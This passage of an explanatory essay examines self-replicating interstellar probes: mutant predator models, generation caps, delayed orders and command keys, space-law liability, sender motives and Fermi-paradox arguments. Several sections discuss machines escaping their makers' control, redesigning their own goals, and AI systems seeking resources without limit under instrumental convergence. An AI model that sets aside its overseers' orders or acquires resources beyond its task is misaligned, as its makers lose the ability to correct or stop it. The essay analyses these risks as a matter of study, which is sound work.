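*K* is the largest number of prey the star can support, *g* is their growth rate, and *h* is the rate at which predators consume them. Predators multiply at a rate *j* by consuming prey and die at a rate *m*. The second equation balances when *R* = *m*/*j*. With Forgan's example values, a star that could support 20,000 prey settles at about 1,000 prey and about 430 predators.

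So the predators remove around 95% of the possible prey, but plenty survive. When Forgan varied growth rates, resources and traffic between stars, the populations sometimes rose and fell over millions of years instead of settling, but large numbers of prey still survived. He kept the stars in fixed positions and assumed their raw materials never ran out.

In Forgan's model, predator probes starve without prey. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think a mutant would probably still be able to use ordinary rock as well. When they add a term that lets predators multiply without prey, the predator population instead keeps growing, consumes the original probes faster than those can copy themselves, and drives them to extinction. The total number of probes ends up about the same, but all of them are mutants.

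This result is much worse than Forgan's for anyone who cares what the probes do. Chen and colleagues nevertheless advise against a "kill" code that would disable badly mutated probes. They count continued growth as success, whether the original or the mutated probes achieve it. They worry that linking a probe's ability to feed to its ability to recognise its own kind could produce predators that eat only the originals, which would slow the growth.

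Distance might protect the original probes from predators. Wiley argues that predators could not catch probes at the expansion front, because both travel at the same top speed and have to stop to make copies. This holds only if their stops are equally long. If ready-made parts cut a predator's stop from 500 years to 100, predators would spread through occupied stars at 5% of light speed, three times as fast as the expansion front, and would eventually catch it.

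All of these models start with a working predator and don't estimate how likely one is. To become a predator, a probe would have to lose the ability to recognise its own kind but still be able to dismantle other probes and use their parts. Random copying errors seem very unlikely to produce that combination if error correction is good, but software that redesigned itself might.

### A cap on copying

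Ellery proposes limiting the number of generations. He models the limit on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, which shorten when a cell divides and restrict many human cells to about 50 divisions. Each machine's memory would have a tail of blank memory cells. Before making a copy, the machine would physically remove one of these cells and give its offspring the shorter tail. Copying would stop when no blank cells were left.

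If each machine makes *r* copies per generation, there are (1 + *r*)ⁱ machines after *i* generations. With two copies each, 13 generations produce about 1.6 million machines and 24 produce about 280 billion. Ellery suggests 24 generations for colonising the Galaxy, but this overlooks distance. At 10 light-years per hop, 24 generations reach 240 light-years, a region with roughly 200,000 stars. Crossing the Galaxy takes 10,000 generations, and a cap that high would not usefully limit the number of machines. A cap on generations would work better for limiting how far the machines could go.

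A line that lost its cap would eventually outgrow the others. It would have no advantage while the capped machines were copying just as fast, but once they stopped, it would be the only line still growing, and 13 generations later it could have 1.6 million members. If one copying in a million destroyed the cap, a 13-generation programme would have about an 80% chance of producing such a line. At one in a trillion, the chance would fall to less than two in a million. The cap therefore has to fail far less often than once in the total number of copies planned.

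Cells can also escape their limit on division, and most cancers do so by switching on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Ellery warns that machines making two copies per generation would need a second counter, whose failure could start the same kind of runaway growth. As a backup, he suggests a stored computer virus that would activate if a machine began a third copy. The virus would reset the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own settings, making them useless for building anything.

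A limit set by the supply of some essential material would be harder to lose through a copying error. For a factory on the Moon, Ellery and Eiben propose that people on Earth control the supply of salt, and that a central depot near the lunar south pole control the supply of several scarce metals. Ellery says that cutting off supplies would not work for an interstellar probe. But the first probe could carry a fixed stock of some part that its descendants couldn't make, such as a chip, and a mutation in a counter could not add to that stock. Incomplete closure, usually a weakness, would then be a safeguard, at least until the machines worked out how to make the part.

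### Orders that take years to arrive

Even machines that copied themselves perfectly might need new instructions. If something went wrong at Proxima Centauri, an order from Earth could not arrive until 8.5 years later. Until then, the machines would depend on the rules, sensors and software that engineers installed before launch. At 1,000 light-years, the wait would be 2,000 years, and a factory that launches a ship every 500 years would launch four in that time.

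A new order sent at the speed of light can at least overtake a probe that is still in flight. If people send it a time *τ* after launch, it reaches a probe travelling at speed *v* after a further *vτ*/(*c* − *v*), where *c* is the speed of light. The table ignores cosmic expansion and assumes *τ* is 100 years.

| Speed of the probe (share of light speed) | Time for the order to catch it |
|---|---|
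| 1% | 1 year |
| 10% | 11 years |
| 50% | 100 years |
| 80% | 400 years |
| 99% | 9,900 years |

A stop order could forbid further copying, but it could not halt a ship that had no fuel or brake. A recall would be much harder, because a probe 1,000 light-years away would need a fresh supply of energy to set off and, at 10% of light speed, 10,000 years to return.

Letting people correct the machines' software would bring a different danger. The machines would need a way to distinguish real orders from forgeries, such as a secret key. Somebody else could take control of the whole fleet if the key leaked, and nobody could correct the machines if its holders lost it. Loss deserves as much attention as a leak, because few human institutions have lasted even 1,000 years.

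A stricter rule would require each factory to report to Earth when it arrived and launch nothing until it received permission. If building a new ship took 500 years, this would cause no delay within 250 light-years, because the answer would arrive before the ship was ready. Beyond that distance the waits would grow quickly. Reaching 1,000 light-years would take about twice as long as without the rule, and crossing the Galaxy would take about a billion years instead of 6 million. Any line of machines that stopped waiting for permission would spread faster than the others once it passed 250 light-years. The rule therefore looks useful for a small programme around the nearest stars but unrealistic for a galactic one.

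### Responsibility under the Outer Space Treaty

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. A government remains responsible even if a company built the probe or the probe's software made the decision.

The treaty does not define continuing supervision. Lawyers usually take it to mean licences, reports and powers to intervene, so a machine can act alone for a time without breaking the rule. But reports from a machine at Proxima Centauri would be more than four years old when they reached the regulator. The most effective supervision would come before launch, when the state could still inspect the design and refuse a licence.

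Liability is harder to establish. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state whose space object damages another state's object in space is liable only if the damage is due to its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible. Anne-Sophie Martin and Steven Freeland discuss the difficulty of applying such rules to intelligent machines in *The Advent of Artificial Intelligence in Space Activities* (2021). A harmful decision by software that had been learning for centuries might be the fault of the programmers, the licensing authority, the operator or nobody.

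Copies make liability even harder to assign. The convention holds liable the state that launched an object or arranged its launch, but a machine built from ore at another star was never launched from Earth. Arguably, the state behind the first probe arranged all the later launches too. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty may be simpler to apply, because it covers national activities regardless of who launched the object. Article VIII adds that ownership of launched objects, including those "constructed on a celestial body", doesn't change because they are in space, but it was hardly written with self-copying machines in mind. No court has had to decide these questions, and a judgment would have no practical effect on a machine that no longer accepted orders.

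### Independent powers or faithful machines

Some writers expect distant outposts to become independent. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlements across the Solar System would probably become rival powers, and that wars between them could threaten humanity. His argument is mainly about people, but capable machines with their own industry would have the same physical means of independence, because they would control local energy and materials and anyone trying to coerce them would need years or centuries to reach them. Carl Sagan and William Newman expected wise civilisations never to build self-replicating machines, because they feared that the replication would run out of control.

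Others think that durable design could prevent this. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could use digital error correction to preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years or longer. Wiley argues that an advanced probe would be at least as intelligent as a person and should notice if one of its offspring was dangerously abnormal. If a danger seems absurd for a group of wise and brilliant humans exploring the Galaxy, he suggests, we should dismiss it for probes too.

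Wiley's test works better against accidental mutation than against machines choosing to act independently. Capable people sent to distant places have often stopped taking orders from home. Britain's American colonies declared independence when a letter took a month or two to cross the Atlantic. An intelligent probe might repair every copying error and still decide that an order from a thousand years ago no longer made sense.

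The disagreement is therefore about how much a probe must be able to change. Ellery and Eiben would fix the settings of its neural networks before launch, so that it couldn't learn, and give it a radio that only receives. They concede that some adjustment may be necessary, because no two locally made circuits are quite alike. They also consider partial control more dangerous than none, because it gives an illusion of control. A fixed design could probably last for thousands of generations, but it might fail at the first star with unfamiliar ores. A probe that could redesign its own furnaces would cope much better, but its builders would need to be sure it couldn't also redesign its goals. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that for a machine with such broad abilities.

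## Would anyone choose to send them?

The United States stopped landing people on the Moon after 1972, although it knew how to continue. A civilisation that could build self-replicating probes might also choose not to send them. The probes could take centuries to achieve anything, so the decision would depend on what the senders valued and how far ahead they looked. The senders might be governments, companies, private groups or machines.

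### What a sender might want

Curiosity has been a reason for nearly every planetary probe so far. Ellery cites the historian Steven Dick, who expects any technical culture to keep extending its knowledge. Ellery adds that probes that copy themselves could examine the whole Galaxy instead of a sample. But telescopes also study other planetary systems, and they keep improving. A probe would have to offer something telescopes can't, such as a close look at living cells.

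The physicist Gregory Matloff surveyed other motives in a 2022 paper, described in Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* A dying civilisation might send out its history, a warning, or a plea to be remembered. Others might want to watch their neighbours, or destroy them with armed probes. Probes could also carry embryos or uploaded minds, plant simple life in the oceans of sterile worlds, or steer evolution already under way. The list does not show how common any of these motives would be, and some of them would not require probes that copy themselves.

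Ellery considers outliving its star the most obvious motive for an old species. He describes a scheme for moving the Earth away from the brightening Sun by sending a large asteroid back and forth between Jupiter and the Earth about a million times, with one pass every 6,000 years. Even that would not help once the Sun had shrunk to a white dwarf. But the Sun has about five billion years of hydrogen left in its core, so this motive gives no reason to launch in any particular century.

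Insurance against other catastrophes is more urgent. An outpost at another star could survive a war, an engineered pandemic or an AI failure at home. A base on Mars would protect against some of the same dangers much more cheaply, so the interstellar outpost is worth its extra cost only against disasters that could spread through the whole Solar System. To survive such a disaster, the outpost would have to be independent, and that independence would make it harder to control.

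Ellery's argument from security starts with the *Dark Forest* hypothesis that civilisations keep quiet for fear of stronger ones. He treats first contact as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is the better choice for each side whatever the other does. A fearful civilisation would then want to scout its surroundings and occupy them first. But the same fear is also a reason not to send probes, because an enemy that found one might trace it back to its makers.

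Another argument for sending them is moral: if every additional life is good, leaving the galaxy empty wastes an opportunity. Ellery repeats an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses about 10¹⁴ potential lives. But Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years.

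### Resources for almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable AI systems would tend to seek resources whatever their goals, because matter and energy help with almost everything. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, including self-preservation, better technology and more resources. He pointed out that self-replicating probes would make resources in space obtainable with very little effort. The sender would need to produce only one successful probe, and its descendants would continue the expansion, which could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful.

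This works best for goals that a machine can pursue anywhere. An AI whose goal was to calculate as many digits of pi as possible could use every star it reached. One whose goal was to keep the people of a single city comfortable would gain much less, because bringing back one tonne of goods from another star at 10% of light speed would take at least as much energy as the world uses in six and a half hours. The city would also have plenty of energy closer to home, since the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much as humanity uses.

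Even a goal that concerns only the home planet could be a reason to expand, for safety. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) considers an AI instructed to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and expects it to spread orders of magnitude faster than the people it serves. Limited goals might not prevent expansion either. Bostrom has suggested that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check that it had counted correctly.

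That last example assumes an AI that pursues certainty above all else. Designers might build one that stopped when a job was probably done, or that gave heavy weight to its owners' objections. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect machines that maximise something without limit to expand, but it doesn't show that future machines will be like that.

### Too cheap to refuse?

Ivliev thinks the decision changes once a civilisation has what he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, an industry that AI systems can maintain and extend beyond the home planet without regular supplies from it. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point. After it, he argues, some quiet expansion takes so few resources and is so useful that not every civilisation will refuse it.

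His example programme launches one small probe a year for 10,000 years, one for each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three others, there would be between a million and a billion outposts after a few million years. Nobody has designed a probe that could build its own successors and be as light as his, which weighs 10 kilograms. But even accelerating a 100-tonne seed factory to 1% of light speed would take little energy compared with what the world already uses.

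Ivliev puts his case as a simple inequality:

*pV* > *c*

*V* is the value a civilisation places on its survival and heritage, *p* is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe in one place would destroy or reset it, and *c* is the share of the civilisation's energy budget that the backup programme would use. The two sides must be in the same units and cover the same period to be compared. A programme that protected people for only 10,000 years would guard against about 1/100,000 of the risk over a billion years.

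The inequality also assumes that the backup works and does no harm. Let *q* be the chance that it saves what the catastrophe would have destroyed, and *r* the chance that the programme itself causes a loss as large as *V*. The condition becomes

(*pq* − *r*)*V* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 10% over the life of the programme and *q* is 1%. The backup then removes a risk of 0.1%. If the machines have more than a 0.1% chance of turning on their makers, the programme is a bad bet even if it costs nothing, and raising *V* makes it worse.

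An inert archive would have an *r* close to zero, but it would preserve knowledge without keeping anyone alive. A seed factory could do more to rebuild a civilisation but would be more dangerous. Ivliev's claim is therefore convincing for a few archives and observatories but much weaker for machines that copy themselves.

### Reasons to stay at home

A probe travelling at 1% of light speed would send its first report from Proxima Centauri about 429 years after launch. Economists often discount future benefits, and at 3% a year a benefit that far away is worth about 1/320,000 of the same benefit today. But people sometimes pay for things they will never see finished, as the builders of medieval cathedrals did, and the wait might not matter to long-lived machines.

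Patience can also be a reason to launch later. In 2006 the researcher Andrew Kennedy analysed how long travellers should wait if engines keep improving. For example, a probe launched 300 years after the slow one, but travelling at 10% of light speed, would reach Proxima Centauri in year 343, about 80 years before the slow probe. Kennedy found that there is a best time to leave, after which waiting longer only delays arrival. Improving engines can therefore justify a long wait, but not a decision never to launch.

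The fear of creating rivals could justify never sending the machines. Machines with their own industry might stop obeying their makers, and a civilisation might prefer safety to expansion. Ivliev answers that this is a reason to limit copying strictly, or to send probes that can't copy themselves. He would let the launching civilisation keep the authority to shut down each outpost, but an order to an outpost 100 light-years away would take a century to arrive.

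Other writers doubt that growth would continue for long enough to fill a galaxy. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum drew on the limits to growth on Earth to argue that civilisations that grow exponentially may exhaust their resources and collapse, while those that last may expand slowly or not at all. If human energy use grew by 1% a year, for example, it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 3,100 years, and, as in McInnes's model, spreading to new stars could not sustain that growth for long. But a civilisation with a stable economy could still send one probe a year, so the need for sustainability is a stronger reason to doubt rapid growth than to doubt expansion.

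#### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart argued in *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012) that advanced civilisations turn inward, packing their computing into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms until it approaches the density of a black hole. Spreading a computer out slows its thinking because signals take longer to travel between its parts. A signal can cross one metre in about three billionths of a second, but would need more than four years to reach Proxima Centauri from Earth. The LessWrong forum post *exponential solitude* calls leaving a rapidly advancing home star "self-sabotage", because the traveller would fall ever further behind.

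This explains why most of a civilisation might stay at home. It's less clear why nobody would send a machine away as a backup, since a single accident could easily destroy a dense computer. Ivliev thinks inward computing could rule out every backup only if the risk of catastrophe were zero or the civilisation placed no value on its long-term future. That goes too far, because a civilisation might also be satisfied with backups around its own star, or be too afraid of the probes to send them.

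#### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017 Armstrong and Sandberg, working with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, suggested that advanced civilisations might be dormant. Erasing one bit of information by releasing heat into the surroundings takes at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and cosmic expansion is cooling it. Once distances double every 12 billion years, the temperature will halve just as often, and after a little over a trillion years it will be about 10³⁰ times lower. The same store of energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

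Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel objected in 2019 that a computer can also erase an unwanted bit by moving the disorder into something orderly, much as a person can swap a scribbled page for a blank one. Each erasure uses up the same amount of order at any temperature, so the number of erasures depends on how much order is available. The universe has vast stores of it today, and waiting does not add to them.

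Even if a civilisation did benefit from waiting, it might want to send machines out first, because stars would keep using up their fuel while it was dormant and somebody else might take what was left. The proposal therefore explains inactive probes better than it explains a decision not to launch any.

#### Leaving the decision to AI

Writing in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed a different reason for restraint. As Ivliev reports his argument, civilisations become too complex for people to manage and hand more strategic decisions to AI. If the main motives for spreading across the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI would find the project unattractive. Apollo lends this some support, because it was largely a contest with the Soviet Union, and American governments lost interest after winning.

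Being rational does not determine what an AI wants. If its owners wanted a monument at Proxima Centauri, it could plan one rationally. Ivliev accepts Popov's point about prestige but argues that an AI could reject a galactic empire and still approve a backup that needs few resources. Popov's argument would rule out expansion only if every other motive also failed.

### Is one willing sender enough?

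Popov, Smart, and Haqq-Misra and Baum could each be right about most civilisations and still miss an exception. Ivliev argues that a single willing civilisation could seed a large region over millions of years, so a theory of restraint has to explain why every civilisation holds back.

If *N* potential senders decide independently, and each has a chance *s* of launching, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*.

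| Potential senders | Chance of a launch if each has a 1% chance | Chance of a launch if each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

These figures depend heavily on the potential senders being independent of one another. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a common obstacle, such as a danger every competent engineer discovers, stops all of them. The chance of a launch then cannot exceed 80%, however many potential senders there are. A launch may also fail. If each sender's probes have a 1% chance of establishing a lasting line, a hundred senders would establish only one on average.

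The number of potential senders depends on the machine. Many governments and some billionaires could afford Parkin's $517 million laser, but it would send tiny probes that could not build anything. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch to other galaxies begins by taking Mercury apart, so everyone else in the Solar System would presumably have to consent, or at least not interfere. A fusion ship carrying a seed factory would have fewer potential senders than the laser but more than the intergalactic launch. Smaller groups could eventually afford one through economic growth, since an economy growing by 2% a year becomes a thousand times larger in about 350 years.

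A strong authority could make itself the only possible sender. Giant lasers and fusion engines are hard to hide, and the factories that make them are easy to inspect, which would help it enforce a ban on other launches. But it would have to keep control for a very long time. If there were a 0.1% chance each century of someone launching successfully despite the ban, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. A reply to *exponential solitude* adds that an oppressive government would give rebels a reason to flee to the stars.

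When many people can act alone, the one who goes ahead may be the one who has misjudged the danger. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the *unilateralist's curse*. If 100 groups each estimated the risk of releasing self-replicating probes, the group with the lowest estimate would be the most likely to launch, even if the other 99 were right to hold back.

### Other civilisations and ours

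The claim that not every civilisation would refrain from sending machines concerns a population of civilisations. If there were 1,000 and each had a 1% chance of expanding, we should expect about ten to expand, but any particular one, including ours, would have a 99% chance of not expanding. Ivliev uses the claim mainly to interpret the lack of alien machines in the Solar System, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which civilisation would have sent them.

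To forecast our own choice, we would have to apply the same reasoning to governments, companies and other groups on Earth, and later perhaps to machines acting for themselves. A launch by at least one of them would become more likely as the technology became cheaper and more of them could afford it. NASA built every probe now leaving the Solar System and aimed none of them at another star.

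## Does the absence of alien machines show that it cannot be done?

Nobody has found a machine in the Solar System that people did not build. If self-replicating probes are possible, and an older civilisation in the Galaxy sent some, the probes have had ample time to get here. Perhaps their absence means that they are impossible.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions "Where is everybody?" According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, he supposed that interstellar travel was not feasible, or that travellers had never come across the Earth. The astronomer Michael Hart later argued that interstellar travel was feasible and that aliens were absent because none existed. If Hart was right, the absence of alien machines does not show that interstellar travel is impossible, because nobody else has existed to try it.

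### The Hart–Tipler argument

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, gave the name "Fact A" to the observation that no intelligent beings from space are on Earth now. With the machines that Frank Tipler added later, the argument runs:

1. If there had been other technological civilisations in the Galaxy, some would have arisen millions of years before ours.
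2. Some of these could have sent settlers or self-replicating machines to other stars.
3. At least one would have done so.
4. The expansion would have reached the Solar System by now.
5. We would have noticed the settlers or machines.
6. We have noticed none, so there were no other technological civilisations in the Galaxy.

Hart defended this by trying to rule out every other explanation of Fact A. To show that travel is feasible, he estimated that a fusion ship could reach 10% of light speed and stop again if it started at about ten times its empty mass. That implies an exhaust speed of nearly 9% of light speed. At the more cautious 3% used earlier, the ship would have to start at about 790 times its empty mass.

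Hart also calculated that an expansion at 10% of light speed would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the pauses between flights lasted as long as the flights. A civilisation would therefore have had too little time only if it set out within the last 2 million years, 1/5,000 of the Galaxy's age. He thought such a recent start would be a remarkable coincidence.

A lack of interest could account for Fact A only if it were universal, as the previous section explained, and also permanent. Hart imagined a species that in 600,000 BC cared only for contemplation, and pointed out that its descendants a thousand years later might prefer space travel. Visitors who came and left would not account for Fact A either, because all other visitors would have had to leave too.

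Hart was thinking mainly of colonists. Tipler (1980), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*, relied on von Neumann machines instead. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, noted that using machines avoids the cost of life support and the fragility of living travellers. In a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes*, Tipler argued that even a civilisation that only wanted to talk would have reason to prefer probes to radio, because it wouldn't have to guess which frequency the other species uses.

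Both men assumed that spreading is possible, and Hart concluded that our descendants would probably occupy most of the Galaxy's habitable planets. Their argument therefore can't show that machines are unable to spread. But someone who is confident that older civilisations existed can use the same reasoning to conclude that another premise is false, possibly the premise that spreading is possible.

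*Self-replicating the Hart-Tipler argument against the existence of extraterrestrial intelligence* defends that premise by arguing that humans are developing self-replication technology today, so if we are typical, others should have done so too. This assumes that the development will succeed, which is the point in question. The premise about choice is equally doubtful. Tipler's *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) simply assumes that intelligent life will inevitably expand off its planet and never stop.

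### Sagan and Newman's reply

Carl Sagan and William Newman answered Tipler in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). According to Ellery, they argued that unchecked machines would turn the Galaxy into about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations, and that the probes would then consume one another, so they expected wise civilisations never to build them.

The figure of 10⁴⁷ probes is not a realistic forecast, because the Galaxy has only enough ordinary matter for about a milligram per probe, and distance would slow the doubling long before then. The danger doesn't depend on the exact number, but limits on copying might contain it.

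Kipping describes three other suggestions from the same paper:

- **The machines avoided us on purpose.** They might have bypassed the Solar System because intelligence was evolving here. Kipping objects that this requires a common policy across the Galaxy, which is hard to maintain when messages take tens of thousands of years. Machines that arrived a billion years ago would also have found no intelligence to protect.
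- **Other machines hunt them.** Kipping rejects this because Forgan's simulated predators left plenty of prey alive. But those predators starved when prey was scarce, while hunters that somebody designed and kept supplied might not.
- **They have not filled every region.** Expansion might resemble slow diffusion and leave large voids, an idea that the percolation models later developed.

Robert Freitas, who designed the interstellar factory described earlier, also rejected the argument, calling it a sophism in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985).

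### What the silence counts against

These replies deny different premises, and we can't tell from the absence of alien machines which denial is correct. Their absence is evidence only against the combined claim that others arose early enough, that they could spread and chose to, and that we would have noticed.

Suppose somebody initially thinks there is a 50% chance that self-replicating probes are feasible. Suppose also that if they are feasible and older civilisations existed, machines would almost certainly be here in plain view. The table shows the effect of finding none.

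| Chance that nobody else arose, before looking | Chance that nobody else arose, after finding no machines | Chance that probes are feasible, after finding no machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 47% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Someone who was almost certain that older civilisations existed should become very doubtful that the probes are possible, while someone who was sure that no other civilisation arose has no reason to change their view. The changes would be smaller in every row but the last if civilisations might choose not to launch probes, or if we might overlook them.

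The answer therefore depends a lot on how likely we are to be alone. According to Ivliev's summary, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2019) that the biological uncertainties are so large that we could plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

The Galaxy could be empty apart from us even if the average estimate of the number of technological species is high. Suppose, as a simplified example, that it has 10 billion suitable planets, and that the chance of a technological species arising on each is equally likely to be one in 100 million or one in 100 trillion. The average number of species is then about 50, but there is a 50% chance that the lower figure is correct, in which case the Galaxy would almost certainly be empty apart from us. Nobody knows how easily life begins, so an empty Galaxy needs no special explanation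 and would not be evidence about what engineering can achieve.

### Filling the universe

Machines from other galaxies might also have reached us. Kipping's preprint of June 2026 extends the Hart–Tipler argument to the whole universe. He treats each galaxy as either untouched or "infected", meaning that something self-spreading has permanently changed it so that new observers like us no longer arise there. The self-spreading thing could be self-replicating probes, but the mathematics doesn't require that.

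The model has three parameters:

- λ is the spawn rate, or how often an untouched galaxy launches an expansion of its own.
- *u* is the speed of an expansion front relative to the galaxies around it.
- *t*_start is the earliest time at which any expansion could begin.

A galaxy stays untouched if it has launched nothing itself and no front has arrived from elsewhere. When events happen independently and at random, and the expected number is *X*, the chance that none happens is e^(−*X*). The probability that a galaxy is still untouched at time *t* is therefore

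*P* = exp(−*X*_self − *X*_wave)

with

*X*_self = λ(*t* − *t*_start)

*X*_wave = (4π/3) λ*n* ∫ χ³ d*t*′

Here *n* is the number of galaxies per unit of comoving volume, and χ is the comoving distance that a front launched at time *t*′ has covered by time *t*. The integral covers launch times from *t*_start to *t*, so *X*_wave is the expected number of launches near enough and early enough to have reached the galaxy. Infected galaxies also send out fronts, but these move no faster than the one that infected them, so they don't need counting separately.

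Kipping bases the start time partly on Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than the Earth. This system suggests that rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. The Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce a technological species, so adding the two figures gives a cautious start of 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Kipping considers a start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang more realistic, because there are probably older rocky planets and evolution may sometimes be faster.

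The table shows how rare launches can be and still fill half the universe by today.

| Speed of the front | Earliest launch after the Big Bang | Galaxies per launch | Stars per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 240,000 | 24 quadrillion |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 million | 100 quadrillion |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 billion | 100 quintillion |

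Launches can be this rare because a front reaches so many galaxies. In the middle row, averaged over launch times, about 700,000 galaxies are close enough to any given galaxy that a launch from one of them would have reached it by now. A front ten times as fast covers 1,000 times the volume, and therefore 1,000 times as many galaxies.

If alien machines had filled half the universe, it would take only ten times as many launches to fill 99.9% of it.

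### What the simplicity buys and hides

Kipping's model has only three parameters, so it's easy to see what determines its result. He argues that critics can dismiss a more elaborate model by rejecting one of its many assumptions. His doesn't depend on a theory of how intelligence evolves or on the assumption that infected galaxies look unusual.

But λ counts successful launches, so it combines the chance that a technological species arises with its ability and willingness to send machines. A tiny λ could mean that life is rare, that the machines don't work or that nobody wants to send them.

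Another difficulty is that the fronts have to cross the gaps between galaxies, which can take millions of years. If machines could fill a galaxy but never leave it, the fronts' speed *u* would be zero between galaxies, and an average of 0.7 launches per galaxy would still leave half of all galaxies untouched. That average is about 700,000 times the rate in the middle row of the table. The cosmic version of the argument therefore depends on a journey much harder than any within the Galaxy.

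Kipping also calls the spawn rate finely tuned, because it must be around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years for us to exist. He compares it with the cosmological constant, which drives cosmic expansion and is vastly smaller than quantum theory would suggest. The comparison is loose, as he partly concedes. A small value is surprising only if there is a reason to expect a large one, and no theory predicts the spawn rate.

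### Two more elaborate models

S. J. Olson published a similar calculation in 2015. In his model, civilisations convert some of the matter they reach into radiation after a delay. The model can also include rival kinds of expansion and the effect of the civilisations' activity on the universe's growth. Kipping describes his own version as a minimal case of Olson's, with one speed, no delay and no effect on the universe's growth. Olson's extra parameters help to study what an expansion would look like or how competitors would divide space, but they aren't needed to show that rare launches can fill a large volume.

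In 2021 Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson proposed the *grabby aliens* model, in which some civilisations expand, visibly change the space they occupy and stop others from arising there. The model relies on *hard steps*, evolutionary transitions so unlikely that each would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires *n* such steps, the chance of completing them by time *t* grows roughly as *t*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is about 64 times as likely to produce intelligence.

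Many small stars will last at least a hundred times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support life for most of that time, most intelligent species should arise in the distant future, and humanity looks surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest that species like ours have to arise early because expanding, "grabby" civilisations will fill the universe long before then.

Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the idea of hard steps in 2025. They proposed that the Earth became suitable for successive kinds of life only as conditions such as its oxygen level changed, and that evolution then proceeded without any very unlikely event. A step that happened only once need not have been improbable, since the organisms that took it may have prevented others from taking it later. If they are right, our arrival date is better evidence about the Earth's history than about alien expansion.

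Their criticism weakens the grabby aliens model but not Kipping's calculation, which uses no hard steps. It could even strengthen the case against machines spreading. Without hard steps, intelligent life might be fairly common, so its rarity would be a less convincing explanation of why we see no sign of it.

### Observers arise only in untouched places

If fronts of machines prevent new observers from arising, every species like ours will find itself in an untouched place, however much of the universe the fronts have taken over. Because of this *selection effect*, the fact that no front has taken over our galaxy may not be evidence that most galaxies are untouched. Kipping examines the effect under the two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence, which give different answers.

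Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers of your kind who actually exist. Such an observer would live in an untouched region whether machines filled 99.9% of the universe or none of it. If our existence is the only evidence, it favours neither possibility. The launch rates in the table are therefore not upper limits under this assumption.

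The *self-indication assumption* gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Kipping assumes that observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, so their number today varies as

*N* ∝ λ e^(−*k*λ)

where *k* depends on the speed and start time. If λ is very small, hardly any observers arise, and if it's very large, fronts take over the places where they could. The number peaks at λ = 1/*k*, when machines have filled 63% of the universe. On this rule we should expect that somebody has launched them.

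Kipping then argues that the absence of aliens is evidence that machines can spread. If they couldn't, the self-indication assumption would favour a universe crowded with civilisations, but we see none. Something must be keeping their numbers down, and spreading machines would do that. He acknowledges that other mechanisms could have the same effect.

This conclusion assumes that the share of civilisations that launch, φ, is fixed. The maximum number of observers is proportional to 1/φ, so halving φ doubles it. The self-indication assumption on its own therefore gives more weight to universes in which almost no civilisations launch, perhaps because launching is impossible. The only evidence against such universes is the apparent emptiness of the sky, and astronomers have so far examined only a small part of the places and signals where civilisations might show up.

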